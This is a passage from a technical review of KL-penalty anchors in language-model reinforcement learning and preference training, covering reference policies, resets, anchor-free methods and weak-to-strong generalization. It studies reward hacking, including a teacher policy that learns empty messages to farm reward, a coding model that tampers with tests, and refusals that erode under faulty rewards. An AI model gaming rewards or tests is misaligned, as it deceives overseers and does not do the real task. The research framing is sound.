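2. Reward training can exploit this uncertainty. It looks for high-scoring behaviour among everything the imitator has not ruled out, and the penalty depends only on how improbable that behaviour is under the imitator.
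3. Policies that earn close to the maximum reward are simple, in the sense that a short program can specify them. "Find the action with the highest reward" takes far fewer words than a description of how a particular person behaves.
4. By Occam's razor, a good imitator is especially reluctant to rule out simple behaviour.

A policy can therefore reach nearly the maximum reward with only a small KL divergence from the base model, however safe the demonstrators were. This is a problem if the reward is imperfect and the only ways to maximise it are harmful, which Cohen and colleagues consider plausible for very capable systems.

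The proof is for Solomonoff induction, an idealised predictor that considers every computable hypothesis and halves a hypothesis's initial weight for each additional bit in its program. An invented example illustrates the core of the proof. Suppose the predictor has watched a cashier behave honestly for a year, during which the till never broke down. One hypothesis is that the cashier is always honest. Another is that the cashier is honest until the till breaks down and then pockets the cash. Both fit the year's records equally well, so the records cannot change their relative weights. If the second hypothesis takes ten more bits to write down, its weight stays at about a thousandth of the first's.

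When the till finally breaks, a policy that starts stealing incurs a penalty of about 6.9 nats, the natural logarithm of 1,024. After the first few thefts, the predictor assigns high probability to more, so the rest add almost nothing to the penalty. Because most of the penalty comes at the start, a long enough stream of rewards will outweigh it.

More training data barely helps. As the data grows, it becomes harder to find a simple event that has never happened before, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest such event grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

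### The silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested part of the argument on Mixtral-8x7B, an open model that had only been pretrained. The trained policy played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the policy received that score as its reward. Unmodified Mixtral was also the reference model for the KL penalty. The researchers found a fixed penalty strength hard to tune, so they instead gave the policy a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for each 256-token conversation.

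The policy learned to send empty messages. When the teacher's message is empty, the student's reply tends to be empty too, and the classifier gives an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. An empty exchange uses very few tokens, so the policy can get this score many times in one conversation. With a budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single line spacing, which left room for more replies. In both cases it used most of the budget early, to start the pattern.

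With a budget of 10 nats, a policy can always follow a pattern to which the anchor gives a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to a student. They infer that the policy moved further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them. Lengthening the conversations without increasing the budget left empty replies about as frequent with 10 nats and made them more frequent with 20. This fits the idea that starting the pattern uses most of the budget and continuing it uses little.

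The experiment supports the first, second and fourth premises much better than the third. Silence is simple and probably optimal for this reward, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that its optimality is not what makes it simple. They also accept that Solomonoff induction is unrealistic and that present models are too weak to test the theory directly. The figure of one in 22,000 is their guess about the training data, and web text may well contain more badly formatted transcripts with empty lines than they suppose. The anchor was also a purely pretrained model, whereas developers usually anchor to an instruction-tuned model, which would presumably assign a lower probability to a silent teacher.

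### A more cautious anchor

Cohen and colleagues propose a different kind of imitator as a remedy. It keeps a set of hypotheses that are still reasonably likely given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. Suppose two hypotheses remain, and one gives three actions the probabilities 0.9, 0.1 and 0, while the other gives them 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. The cautious imitator assigns 0.6, 0.1 and 0. These add up to 0.7, so it asks a person for help in the remaining 30 per cent of cases.

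If the set of hypotheses includes the true description of the demonstrators, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrators do. A policy within a KL budget of the imitator is therefore within the same budget of the demonstrators, and it never does anything they would never do. In the cashier example, the always-honest hypothesis is enough on its own to rule out theft. The imitator asks for help less often over time, but nobody knows how to compute it for a real language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might stand in for the set of hypotheses, though they hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic.

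*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a practical procedure with a similar logic, but it filters the outputs of finished models instead of training a new one. The procedure draws a response from one of several models at random, and is more likely to accept it if even the models that assign it the lowest probabilities still give it a fair one. It abstains after a set number of rejections. With two models, a single round and the strictest setting, it gives the same result as the example above, with probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0, and no answer 30 per cent of the time.

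Any anchor of this kind is open to the objection that it limits a system to what people can do. Cohen and colleagues concede that a penalty strong enough to prevent radically inhuman behaviour could limit superhuman ability, and claim only that their approach could lead to "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance". In a LessWrong discussion with the same title as the paper, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter wrote that the plan works until someone wants an AI to do something they could not do themselves. The argument is that people can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have thought of the steps to reach it. Another participant replied that anyone who can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation can probably extrapolate from past behaviour too.

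The objection is stronger than this exchange suggests, because intricate behaviour can use far more of a KL budget than simple behaviour. Suppose the anchor would play the best move in a chess position 5 per cent of the time. Always playing that move uses 3 nats, and doing the same for 40 moves uses 120, far more than the budgets in the experiment. Staying silent for an entire conversation used less than 20 nats. A budget tight enough to exclude a crude exploit may therefore also exclude a long series of excellent but unusual decisions. However, 10 nats is enough to restrict a policy to the best one in 22,000 of the anchor's responses, which could be much better than its typical response.

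### Anchors that lack rare good behaviour

Developers who want a small model often train it on the outputs of a larger one (distillation) and then align the small model. Cha and Cho (2025), in *Why Alignment Must Precede Distillation*, argue that developers should align the larger model first and then distil it. Distillation tends to keep a teacher's common behaviours and lose its rare ones. If developers want one of those rare behaviours, the small model is a poor reference point for recovering it.

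Cha and Cho's cleanest test uses points on a plane instead of text. The true distribution has eight clusters. A broad model with six components represents the larger language model, and a narrow model with three or four components, distilled from the broad one, represents the small one. The reward is highest at the centre of one chosen cluster. Before any alignment, the broad model placed more than twice as many points in the region of highest reward as the three-component model. Cha and Cho then compared aligning before distilling with distilling before aligning, running each order 20 times at each setting, with several training algorithms and penalty strengths. Both orders produced equally small models, but aligning first almost always gave a higher reward and usually more consistent results. Training the narrow model for longer did not close the gap.

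With $\beta$ at 1 or above, the distil-first models sometimes covered the true distribution better overall but were worse at hitting the chosen cluster. An evaluation based on coverage alone would then have favoured the models that failed at their task.

Cha and Cho repeated the comparison with SmolLM2, a family of small open language models, using a broad model with 360 million parameters and a narrow one with 135 million. Over three runs for each order, aligning first gave higher rewards with both PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO, but slightly lower coverage with DPO.

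This second experiment is weaker evidence about rare behaviour than the title implies. The broad anchor was also almost three times as large as the narrow one, so the advantage may have come from the larger model's capacity to learn. Cha and Cho also took the reward from a model they had deliberately concentrated on the most common kinds of text, so the policies were learning to write more typical sentences. A better test would use two anchors of equal size, only one of which had lost the desired behaviour. Clay and colleagues' experiment with the film quotation comes closer to this and supports the same conclusion.

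The paper's theory also overstates how much the penalty blocks rare behaviour. The penalty depends on the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the anchor's. When training starts from the anchor, that ratio is one, and the penalty grows only as the policy makes the response more common. Cha and Cho's claim that the penalty on a desirable response becomes infinite as the anchor's probability for it approaches zero therefore doesn't hold at the start of training. Their other point, that training seldom gets to reward a rare response, does hold then.

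### Anchors that rank the wrong answer higher

In DPO, the anchor can weaken training even when the right answer is in the data. For each preference pair, let $\Delta_\theta$ be the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one under the policy, and $\Delta_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the same quantity under the anchor. The strength of the push towards the preferred response is proportional to

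$$\sigma\big(-\beta(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\mathrm{ref}})\big).$$

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization*, give an example with $\beta = 1$. The anchor's log-odds are −3, so it makes the rejected response about 20 times as likely as the preferred one. After some training, the policy's log-odds are −1, so the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely. The weight on this pair has nevertheless fallen from an initial 0.5 to 0.12, because the policy is already doing much better than the anchor. Yuan and colleagues call this premature satisfaction. With a neutral anchor, the weight would be 0.73.

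The drop in weight is premature only if the goal is to match the label. DPO has the same optimum as penalised RLHF, and that optimum can favour the less popular answer, as it did when the policy in the opening example still answered A 97.7 per cent of the time. The weight falls because the policy is approaching this compromise between the labels and the reference model. With $\beta = 0.1$, the weight in Yuan and colleagues' example would be 0.45, so at common settings the effect matters mainly when the reference model is wrong by a wide margin. Such margins are likely for whole responses, which can run to hundreds of tokens.

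Models often give the rejected response in a preference pair a higher probability than the preferred one. Yuan and colleagues checked three versions of Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. Even the best version, which had already been through preference training, did this in about 45 per cent of pairs. Length probably accounts for some of this, since a better answer can have a lower total probability just because it is longer.

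HyPO, a correction to DPO, treats the anchor as neutral whenever the anchor ranks a pair wrongly and otherwise leaves DPO unchanged. With the same starting model, anchor and settings, the policy ranked 60.4 per cent of held-out pairs correctly when trained with HyPO, compared with 55.9 per cent with DPO. An automated judge preferred HyPO's answers 55.9 per cent of the time.

The paper's headline figure, an average relative improvement of 41.2 per cent over DPO, measures the full method, which combines this correction with a better anchor and a requirement that the policy favour the preferred response by an additional margin. On the Llama-3 models, the full method raised the average win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, by 8.9 percentage points. The correction alone raised it by 4.7 points. Removing only the better anchor from the full method reduced the gain by 4.1 points,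 so the choice of anchor mattered almost as much as the correction.

### What the anchor protects

Xiao and colleagues tried to remove the KL penalty's bias toward the reference model by replacing the penalty with a pure reward for variety, which in theory makes the policy match human preferences exactly. With OPT-1.3B, this produced gibberish. Perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is token by token, was about 2,340, compared with about 7 under ordinary RLHF. Almost all possible strings of tokens are meaningless, and the reward model's scores for such strings are unreliable. Llama-2-7B held up much better, with a perplexity of 7.15 compared with 5.48 under ordinary RLHF, so the risk of gibberish seems to depend heavily on the model.

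The paper's final method brings back the anchor only for this purpose. It rewards variety among responses that are reasonably likely under the anchor and applies the KL penalty to the others. The mismatch with the reward model's preferences fell by 29 per cent for Llama and 41 per cent for OPT in the most favourable comparisons, and by 13 per cent for Llama with $\beta = 0.1$. The responses also became about twice as long and, by the paper's entropy measure, were usually less varied than under ordinary RLHF.

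The anchor also limits the damage from a faulty reward, though the silent teacher is evidence both for and against this. GPT-3.5, acting as a judge, preferred the untrained model to the policy with a 10-nat budget in 85 per cent of comparisons, and preferred the 10-nat policy to the 20-nat one in 82 per cent. Training on this reward made the teacher worse, but less so under the tighter budget. Cohen and colleagues connect this to earlier work by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, who trained models on an imperfect copy of a known reward. As the policy moved away from its anchor, the true reward first rose and then fell.

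KL is also a better safeguard than some alternatives. Cohen and colleagues consider a limit on total variation distance, which adds up the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. They prove that under such a limit, the best policy makes only the actions that maximise the faulty reward more likely, even when the anchor is a perfect copy of a trusted person. It moves as much probability to this exploit as the limit allows. A KL penalty for the same shift is large if the exploit is very rare under the anchor.

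The same protection applies to individual labels. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that when a label is wrong and the anchor ranks the pair correctly, HyPO pushes the policy harder towards the mistake than DPO would. HyPO assumes that the label is right whenever it conflicts with the anchor's ranking. When raters disagree on a third of pairs, that assumption will often be false, and it may be better to let the anchor weaken the effect of some labels.

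The evidence that the penalty preserves knowledge is weaker. InstructGPT already had a KL penalty but still needed an extra term for pretraining text. HyPO ignores the anchor on many pairs, yet Yuan and colleagues report that it did at least as well as the methods they compared it with on tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Slocum and colleagues found that models with a weaker pull towards the anchor answered multiple-choice questions about as accurately as ordinary DPO models.

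Fluent text does not guarantee acceptable behaviour either. The opening post of a LessWrong discussion, *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base*, suggests that keeping changes to a policy small makes extreme ways of earning reward less likely. A commenter replies that the penalty mostly works sentence by sentence, so it prevents gibberish, but a model can still write "long beautiful paragraphs" that end in a decision to cheat. A simple calculation supports the commenter. Suppose a coding model earns 1 if its program passes a set of tests and 0 if it fails, and it can pass only by tampering with the tests. With $\beta = 0.1$, tampering becomes the more likely choice if the anchor would do it more than about once in 22,000 attempts.

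## Replacing, updating or removing the anchor

A KL penalty builds the anchor's tendencies into the best policy that training can reach. Lowering the penalty's coefficient, β, weakens their influence. Developers can also choose a stronger model as the anchor, update the anchor during training, or remove it.

### Stronger anchors

In early DPO work, the anchor was almost always the fine-tuned model from which training started, and β was often 0.1. Liu, Liu and Cohan (2024) questioned both choices in *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization*, using experiments on two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and Tulu 2. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 804 prompts with GPT-4's own answers, and the score is the percentage of comparisons the model won, corrected for length.

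With the usual anchor, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised Mistral's score from 14.0 to 16.3, but at 0.005 it fell to 12.4. Tulu did best at 0.02 and produced degenerate text at 0.005. Weak penalties allowed extreme changes in the probabilities of a few tokens. The token that ends a response lost the most probability, and Mistral's best version wrote answers about 75 per cent longer than the original model's.

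Liu and colleagues then kept the starting models but replaced the anchor with a stronger one. They tried a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with better instruction tuning, which scored 20.6 on its own, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, which scored 34.4. The table lists the best score for each anchor and the β that produced it.

| Model in training | Before DPO | Itself as anchor | Stronger Mistral as anchor | Llama 3 70B as anchor |
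|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 7.6 | 16.3 (β = 0.01) | 20.3 (β = 1) | 15.4 (β = 0.01) |
| Tulu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 (β = 0.02) | 7.9 (β = 1) | 11.2 (β = 1) |

Each model gained only from the anchor in its own family (Tulu 2 is a fine-tuned Llama 2). Liu and colleagues infer that a stronger anchor helps if it is similar enough to the model being trained. Two models and two outside anchors are weak evidence for a general rule, and with 804 prompts, chance could produce a gain of about the 0.7 points seen for Tulu.

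The change in the best β is more informative. Mistral scored highest at β = 1, just below the anchor's own score. At that setting, preferences shift the anchor's odds far less than at 0.01, so the optimum lies close to the anchor. Even at β = 10, where the preference data barely alter the optimum, Mistral reached 18.7. The stronger model probably served as a target as much as a constraint, with DPO partly training Mistral to copy it.

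Later work, including Yuan and colleagues' tests of HyPO, supports using a better anchor. For long reinforcement learning runs, developers now mostly take this anchor from the run itself, which also guarantees the similarity that Liu and colleagues thought necessary.

### Resets and moving averages

To reset the anchor, the developer runs ordinary penalised training for some number of updates, then copies the current policy and makes the copy the new anchor. The KL divergence drops to zero because the policy and anchor are now identical. Training then continues until the next reset, with the same β applied to any movement away from the new anchor.

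If each round reaches its exact optimum, it multiplies the previous policy's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales them. After $t$ rounds,

$$\pi_t(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(t\,r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

which is also the optimum of one long run against the original anchor with a penalty strength of $\beta/t$. Take the earlier example with three answers, where the best one started at 1 per cent. With $\beta = 0.5$ and a fixed anchor, it could reach only 6 per cent. With resets it goes to 6, 26, 60, 84 and then 94 per cent, the same result that $\beta = 0.1$ gave in one run.

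The policy ends each round within about 0.3 nats of its current anchor, and the five divergences add up to 0.9. But the final policy is 4.2 nats from the original model. KL divergences along a path don't add up to the divergence between its ends, so the small values logged after each reset are a poor measure of total drift.

The first RLHF work on language models kept the anchor fixed and controlled drift by adjusting β instead, as Lambert describes. A controller raised β when the KL divergence exceeded a chosen target and lowered it when the divergence fell below the target. This sets a limit on total drift from the starting model, which a developer loses by resetting the anchor.

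A moving average replaces the jumps with a gradual shift. After every update, the anchor's weights move a small way towards the policy's:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{anchor}} \leftarrow \eta\,\theta_{\mathrm{anchor}} + (1-\eta)\,\theta.$$

With $\eta = 0.99$, each update moves the anchor 1 per cent of the way towards the current policy. If the policy moved at a steady pace, the anchor would eventually lag about 100 updates behind it.

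Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, use a local approximation to analyze the gap between the policy and a moving anchor. The gap stays stable as long as the product of the learning rate, β and a measure of how sensitive the policy is to its weights remains below $1+\eta$, though it oscillates when that product is above $\eta$. Their equations also imply that if the reward pushes the policy constantly, a fixed anchor pulls harder the further the policy moves and eventually stops it. A moving anchor would only slow the policy, because the gap settles at a constant size while both models keep moving.

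Zhang and Ba's method beat GRPO, a standard algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. With it, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model scored 53.9 per cent on olympiad mathematics, compared with 50.8 under GRPO. A 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine rose from 29.7 to 45.8 per cent on one benchmark. The method also estimates the KL divergence more precisely, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the moving anchor.

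### Coverage collapse

Since exact resets lead to the same policy as a smaller β, their advantage has to come from the route that training takes. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* analyses that route in terms of coverage, which it defines as

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_{x}\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^\star_x \mid x)}\right],$$

where $\mathcal{Y}^\star_x$ is the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. This is the average number of attempts the policy needs to produce an optimal response, so a low number means good coverage. Hard prompts dominate it. A model that succeeds half the time on one prompt and 1 per cent of the time on another has a coverage of 51. If coverage is 6, drawing 120 responses and keeping the best misses the optimum at most 5 per cent of the time, without any training.

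The paper's central negative result is that training with REINFORCE, the simple policy-gradient algorithm on which PPO and GRPO build, can lose this starting advantage. For any small target gap $\varepsilon$ between the policy's average reward and the maximum, there is a one-prompt problem, with base-model coverage of at most 6, where training first makes the optimal response exponentially rare. At its worst, coverage is of the order of $\exp(c/\sqrt{\varepsilon})$ for some constant $c$. The average reward rises throughout, but reaching the target also takes exponentially many updates. The proof uses exact gradients and gives every response its own parameter, so neither sampling noise nor interference between responses explains these effects.

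A small invented case shows how average reward can rise while coverage falls. The best response has reward 1 and probability 0.2, a decent one has reward 0.9 and probability 0.6, and a thousand worthless ones share the remaining probability. The average reward is 0.74. With a learning rate of 1, REINFORCE changes each response's logit, the score from which the model computes its probability, by the response's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The best response's logit rises by 0.2 × 0.26 = 0.052 and the decent one's by 0.6 × 0.16 = 0.096. After one update, the average reward is 0.752, but the probability of the best response falls from 20.0 to 19.7 per cent because the decent response gains more probability than the worthless ones lose. Here the best response eventually recovers. In the paper's construction, it becomes so rare that it contributes almost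 nothing to the gradient, and the reward barely changes for a long time.

A penalty with a fixed anchor doesn't prevent this. For the policy to get within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum reward, β must be at most on the order of $\varepsilon$, and reverse KL penalises lost behaviour only lightly in any case. If the anchor gives a response a probability of one sixth and the policy drops it, keeping the others in proportion, the divergence is ln(6/5), or 0.18 nats. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is equivalent to losing only 0.0018 in reward, and it becomes strong only once coverage has already collapsed.

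Resets allow a large β, because no single round has to reach the final policy. Each round's target is close to its anchor, which makes it easier to find, and in the exact case every round makes optimal responses more likely. The paper proves that the approach tolerates small errors. If each of $T$ rounds ends close enough to its target, the final gap is at most

$$\frac{\beta \ln(2\,\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{base}})}{T},$$

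and on most prompts no policy along the way produces optimal responses less than half as often as the base model. With a coverage of 6 and $\beta = 1$, a gap of 0.05 takes 50 rounds.

For those 50 rounds, the theorem's "close enough" is strict, requiring every round to end within about $2 \times 10^{-7}$ nats of its target, and "most prompts" means at least 77 per cent. The paper notes that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch of responses instead of solving each round properly. Its full guarantees for simplified versions of PPO and GRPO also assume that training adjusts only a linear layer on top of fixed features, that the reward is linear in the same features, and that each response is a single action. Under those assumptions, the number of updates grows roughly as $1/\varepsilon^3$ instead of exponentially.

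The collapse theorem shows that a fixed anchor can fail badly, but not how often this happens in language models. In a simulation of a similar constructed problem, training with an anchor reset every 100 updates avoided the plateau.

### Resets in large training runs

ProRL, a 2025 recipe for long reinforcement learning runs, made resets well known. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), standard training on checkable tasks stalls after a few hundred steps because the KL penalty grows until it dominates the objective. ProRL periodically copies a recent policy into the anchor and clears the optimiser's running record of past gradients.

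*Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes what prompted such resets in one long project. When the developers extended a run, the model's score on Codeforces programming problems dropped sharply. In other cases, progress levelled off and the KL divergence from the anchor spiked. Resetting the anchor and the optimiser together restored stability and allowed further gains, but the optimiser reset might have contributed as much as the anchor reset.

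*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) trains models to reason in a target language and resets the anchor late in training, when they have to use that language almost exclusively. Removing the reset and the KL penalty together lowered performance substantially, but the experiment has a similar gap because it doesn't separate their effects.

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a more careful test in *ARMOR*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model without a penalty until its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, began to fall while its training reward kept rising. Both scores measured correctness, so the model was learning solution patterns that worked on the training problems but carried over poorly to new ones, rather than exploiting a faulty scorer.

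They then resumed training from the best checkpoint, using it as the anchor and trying different penalties. With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the score still collapsed, but later. With β = 1, it stayed stable but stopped improving. When they used the original base model as the anchor instead, the score deteriorated rapidly, which is evidence that a fixed starting point can be a poor anchor late in training.

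Huang and colleagues measured the KL divergence in both directions after 100 further steps. A stronger penalty sharply reduced the reverse KL, the quantity in the objective, but had much less effect on the forward KL, which is large when the policy has dropped things the anchor would do. They argue that this happens because the policy can narrow to a few shortcuts with little penalty, provided the anchor already used them.

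Huang and colleagues' remedy, ARMOR, adds one correct response from the anchor to every group of responses the model learns from. It also replaces the penalty with a weighted mixture of the policy and the anchor, which it optimises directly. When training continued from the best checkpoints, ARMOR raised average mathematics scores from 40.6 to 45.8 per cent for the Qwen mathematics model and from 45.6 to 54.3 per cent for a newer 8-billion-parameter model. Resetting the anchor every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave a higher peak than never resetting it. They chose all checkpoints by their AIME 2024 scores, which biases the results on that benchmark upwards, but AIME 2025 scores also rose.

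These experiments do not directly test the coverage theorem. The plain KL runs changed the anchor once and then held it fixed, and they stagnated at β = 1, as the theory predicts for a fixed anchor. The study did not test the theory's recommendation, which is to combine a strong penalty with repeated resets. The failure was also in generalisation, whereas the theorem concerns the reward being optimised.

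### Training without an anchor

Removing the anchor from preference training requires another way to score responses. SimPO, the best-known method, uses the average log-probability per token and asks the preferred response to lead by a margin $\gamma$:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log \pi(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log \pi(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right),$$

where $y_w$ and $y_l$ are the preferred and rejected responses and $|y|$ is a response's length in tokens. (Here β only scales the scores and is no longer the strength of a KL penalty.) Dividing by length matters. Liu and colleagues tried an objective based on total log-probability with no anchor, and its answers were twice as long as those of their best DPO model and scored 3.4 points lower.

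*Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment* (Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane, 2026) compares training with and without a frozen anchor by tracking the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. With a frozen anchor, learning slows as the policy moves away from it, while methods without one keep learning but risk unlimited drift. Even with its anchor, DPO's log-odds grow without limit, though ever more slowly, if the labels all agree. Disagreement among the labels stops the growth. Xu and colleagues therefore treat 5 per cent of SimPO's labels as if they were reversed, so that the log-odds settle at a finite value. This worked well in their tests on three models.

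*Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (Çağatan and Akgün, 2025) shows that SimPO's objective corresponds to reinforcement learning with a bonus for varied output in place of the KL penalty. SimPO learns from a fixed set of responses, but Çağatan and Akgün also tried this form of reinforcement learning on responses the model writes itself. They trained models to summarise online posts, using a learned reward model. A 1-billion-parameter model trained with a KL penalty beat the reference summaries in 50 to 55 per cent of comparisons, up from 30 to 35 per cent before reinforcement learning. With the variety bonus, it over-optimised the reward at the learning rate that suited the KL penalty. At a tenth of that rate it did reasonably well, but so did a run with no bonus. A 2.8-billion-parameter model got worse than its starting point in every run without an anchor, even at a twentieth of the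 learning rate that worked with the KL penalty.

Training with $\beta = 0$ has become routine on tasks with checkable answers. The OLMo 2 run from Lambert's lecture applied GRPO directly to a 7-billion-parameter pretrained model for about a million responses. Its reward climbed without a penalty, and Lambert calls the shape of its curves healthy. The developers of GLM-5, a large open model, dropped the penalty to speed up learning. For TMax, a model that works in a computer terminal, a small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so its developers set $\beta$ to zero.

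These runs still cap or discard updates where the policy differs too much from the slightly older copy that generated the batch. Lambert reports that in long tasks with tools, this mismatch now causes more trouble than distance from the starting model.

A method described as having no anchor can still be anchored to the policy from one batch earlier. Lambert lists recent Kimi models as having no KL penalty and no reference policy. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* classes the training objective of the earlier Kimi K1.5 and K2 as a form of reset, because it fits the ratio between the new policy and the previous one to the reward. Under both descriptions, the objective does not refer to the starting model.

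### What accumulated drift can cost

Suppose a model refuses a harmful request 99 per cent of the time, and a reward model mistakenly scores complying 0.1 higher than refusing. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a fixed anchor, the best policy complies 2.7 per cent of the time, however long training lasts. With resets, each completed round multiplies the odds of complying by 2.7, so the model complies 60 per cent of the time after five rounds and 99.6 per cent after ten. The reward error stays the same, but each reset reduces the influence of the model's original tendency to refuse.

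The same arithmetic applies to questions on which people reasonably disagree. In the earlier case of a 30 to 70 split, an evenly split anchor and $\beta = 1$ gave the right shares. With resets, the shares are right only after the first round, and after five rounds the minority's answer falls to 1.4 per cent. Preserving coverage doesn't help, because coverage counts only the highest-reward responses, and the minority's answer isn't among them.

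Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, analyse forgetting in a simplified model where old and new behaviour form two clusters. A method that reweights a frozen reference can retain old behaviour only as far as the reference still contains it. If an old behaviour has shrunk from 20 to 2 per cent of responses by the time the anchor is reset, the new anchor protects only the remaining 2 per cent.

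Measured forgetting is often milder than this might suggest. Lambert describes a study in which the KL divergence from the original model, measured on the new task, closely predicted forgetting, with an $R^2$ of 0.96. Reinforcement learning tended to find solutions close to the starting model even without a penalty. In a navigation task whose directions changed between training and testing, reinforcement learning raised accuracy from 80.8 to 91.8 per cent, while supervised fine-tuning cut it to 1.3 per cent. ARMOR's science and general knowledge scores rose in two of its three main settings and fell by between one and two points in the third.

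These tests all measure knowledge and skill. A model that still answers science questions after several resets may no longer admit uncertainty or refuse the requests it used to refuse.

The main reason for caution about carrying the results over is that a learned reward model is reliable mainly near its training data, and resets move the policy away from that data. This differs from mathematics, where a correct answer stays correct however far the policy has moved. Even automatic checks can be wrong, though. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* describes a model that answered a Thai mathematics question in a jumble that included English and Chinese, and a language detector rated the response more than 99.9999 per cent Thai.

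The best evidence that resets can also help with learned rewards comes from *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026). On the same kind of summarisation task, resets improved the results and left the policy in regions where the reward model was more accurate. Ackermann and colleagues argue that a sudden peak in the reward is more likely to be an error than a sign of quality, and that resets favour flatter regions, where small changes to a response hardly affect its score. Penalising large gradients directly worked even better and let them drop the KL penalty.

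That explanation covers some errors better than others. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not rule out flat regions where the reward is wrong. A reward model that overrates one odd piece of formatting has a sharp peak, but one that consistently scores flattery above candour is wrong across a broad area, where flatness can't be used to detect the error. Errors about values and conduct may often be broad in this way.

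Developers who move or remove the anchor can still log the KL divergence from the original model, as in the OLMo run, though the number is hard to interpret on its own. In Çağatan and Akgün's runs without an anchor, the two model sizes ended at almost the same divergence, but only the larger one had collapsed.

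## How relative scores depend on the models they are measured against

After training, developers often evaluate a model by comparing it with other models. Some scores measure the fraction of the gap between two other models that the trained model has closed. Others measure the fraction of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answers to another model's.

### Gap recovered

The first kind of score needs a floor and a ceiling, which mark 0 and 1:

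$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Suppose the student, the model under test, scores 75. With a floor of 60 and a ceiling of 80, it has covered 15 of the 20 points between them, so its gap recovered is 0.75. If the ceiling model reaches only 76, perhaps because nobody tuned its training properly, the same student gets 0.94. If the ceiling stays at 80 but the floor is 70, it gets 0.50.

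A high score is more sensitive to the ceiling than to the floor. For a student that has recovered a share $p$ of a gap of $g$ points, raising the ceiling by one point lowers the score by about $p/g$, and raising the floor by one point lowers it by about $(1-p)/g$. In the first case above, these are 0.0375 and 0.0125. The ceiling is usually also the harder of the two to determine.

The measure comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a study at OpenAI. RLHF relies on people who can tell good answers from bad ones, and the study asks what happens when models do things that people can no longer evaluate. Since such models did not exist, Burns and colleagues put a weak model in the place of the human supervisor:

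1. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the floor. It then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They fine-tuned a large pretrained model on those flawed labels. This is the student.
3. They fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its accuracy is the ceiling.

A student that copies its supervisor exactly, including its mistakes, scores 0. A student can score higher if pretraining has already taught it most of the task, because the labels then only need to indicate which task is wanted. Later work, such as *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), kept both the setup and the formula.

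With models from the GPT-4 family, students almost always beat their supervisors, but by very different margins. On 22 language classification tasks, they recovered more than 20 per cent of the gap even with very weak supervisors, and the largest students often recovered over half. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from near zero with the smallest supervisors to above 40 per cent when supervisor and student were close in size. On predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment training, students recovered roughly 10 per cent. Adding a loss term that reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions raised median recovery on the language tasks from about 25 to nearly 80 per cent when the difference in size was greatest, but no method worked in every setting.

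Burns and colleagues describe the ceiling as, intuitively, everything the strong model knows. Measuring it requires correct labels, which nobody would have in the situation the experiment imitates. Researchers can therefore use gap recovered only on tasks that people can already check. Burns and colleagues give two reasons those tasks may be too easy a test. Pretraining text is full of human-level work, so human-level ability may be unusually easy to draw out. Future models may also imitate human errors more easily than today's models imitate the errors of a small network.

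### What the floor and ceiling leave out

Gap recovered also depends on how supervisor and student are matched. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Discrepancies are Virtue*, analyse a simplified regression problem in which each model bases its predictions on a limited number of features. Noise in the supervisor's training labels produces errors in its predictions. The student inherits these errors in the features that both models use, but averages them out elsewhere if it sees enough examples. When label noise is the only important source of error and the student has plenty of examples, the gap recovered is at least

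$$1 - \frac{\text{shared features}}{\text{supervisor's features}}.$$

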